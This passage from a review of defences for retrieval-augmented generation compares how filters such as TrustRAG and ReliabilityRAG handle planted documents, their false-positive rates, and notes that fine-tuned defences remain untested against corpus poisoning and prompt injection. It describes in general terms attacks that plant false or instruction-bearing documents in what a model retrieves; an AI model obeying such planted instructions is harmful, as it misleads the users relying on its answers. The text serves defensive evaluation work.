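Twelve of the evaluations also did not report a false-positive rate, the share of clean documents that a filter wrongly removes. In Kumar and Sahaym's own tests, this rate was 24% for TrustRAG's clustering and 42% for a contradiction filter based on ReliabilityRAG. Removing clean documents does not always lower accuracy, because several documents may contain the same answer. In Shen and colleagues' tests, ReliabilityRAG scored about as well as plain RAG when there was no attack.

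### Fine-tuned models remain untested

None of these comparisons includes RbFT, RAAT or RetRobust. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists all three as training-based defences but reports no results for them under attack.

The defences' scores on ordinary benchmarks are a weak guide to how well they would handle planted documents. RbFT and RAAT both train on false passages, which might help against corpus poisoning, but an attacker doesn't have to write in the style of those passages. Neither method trains on documents that contain instructions, so there is little reason to expect either to protect against prompt injection.
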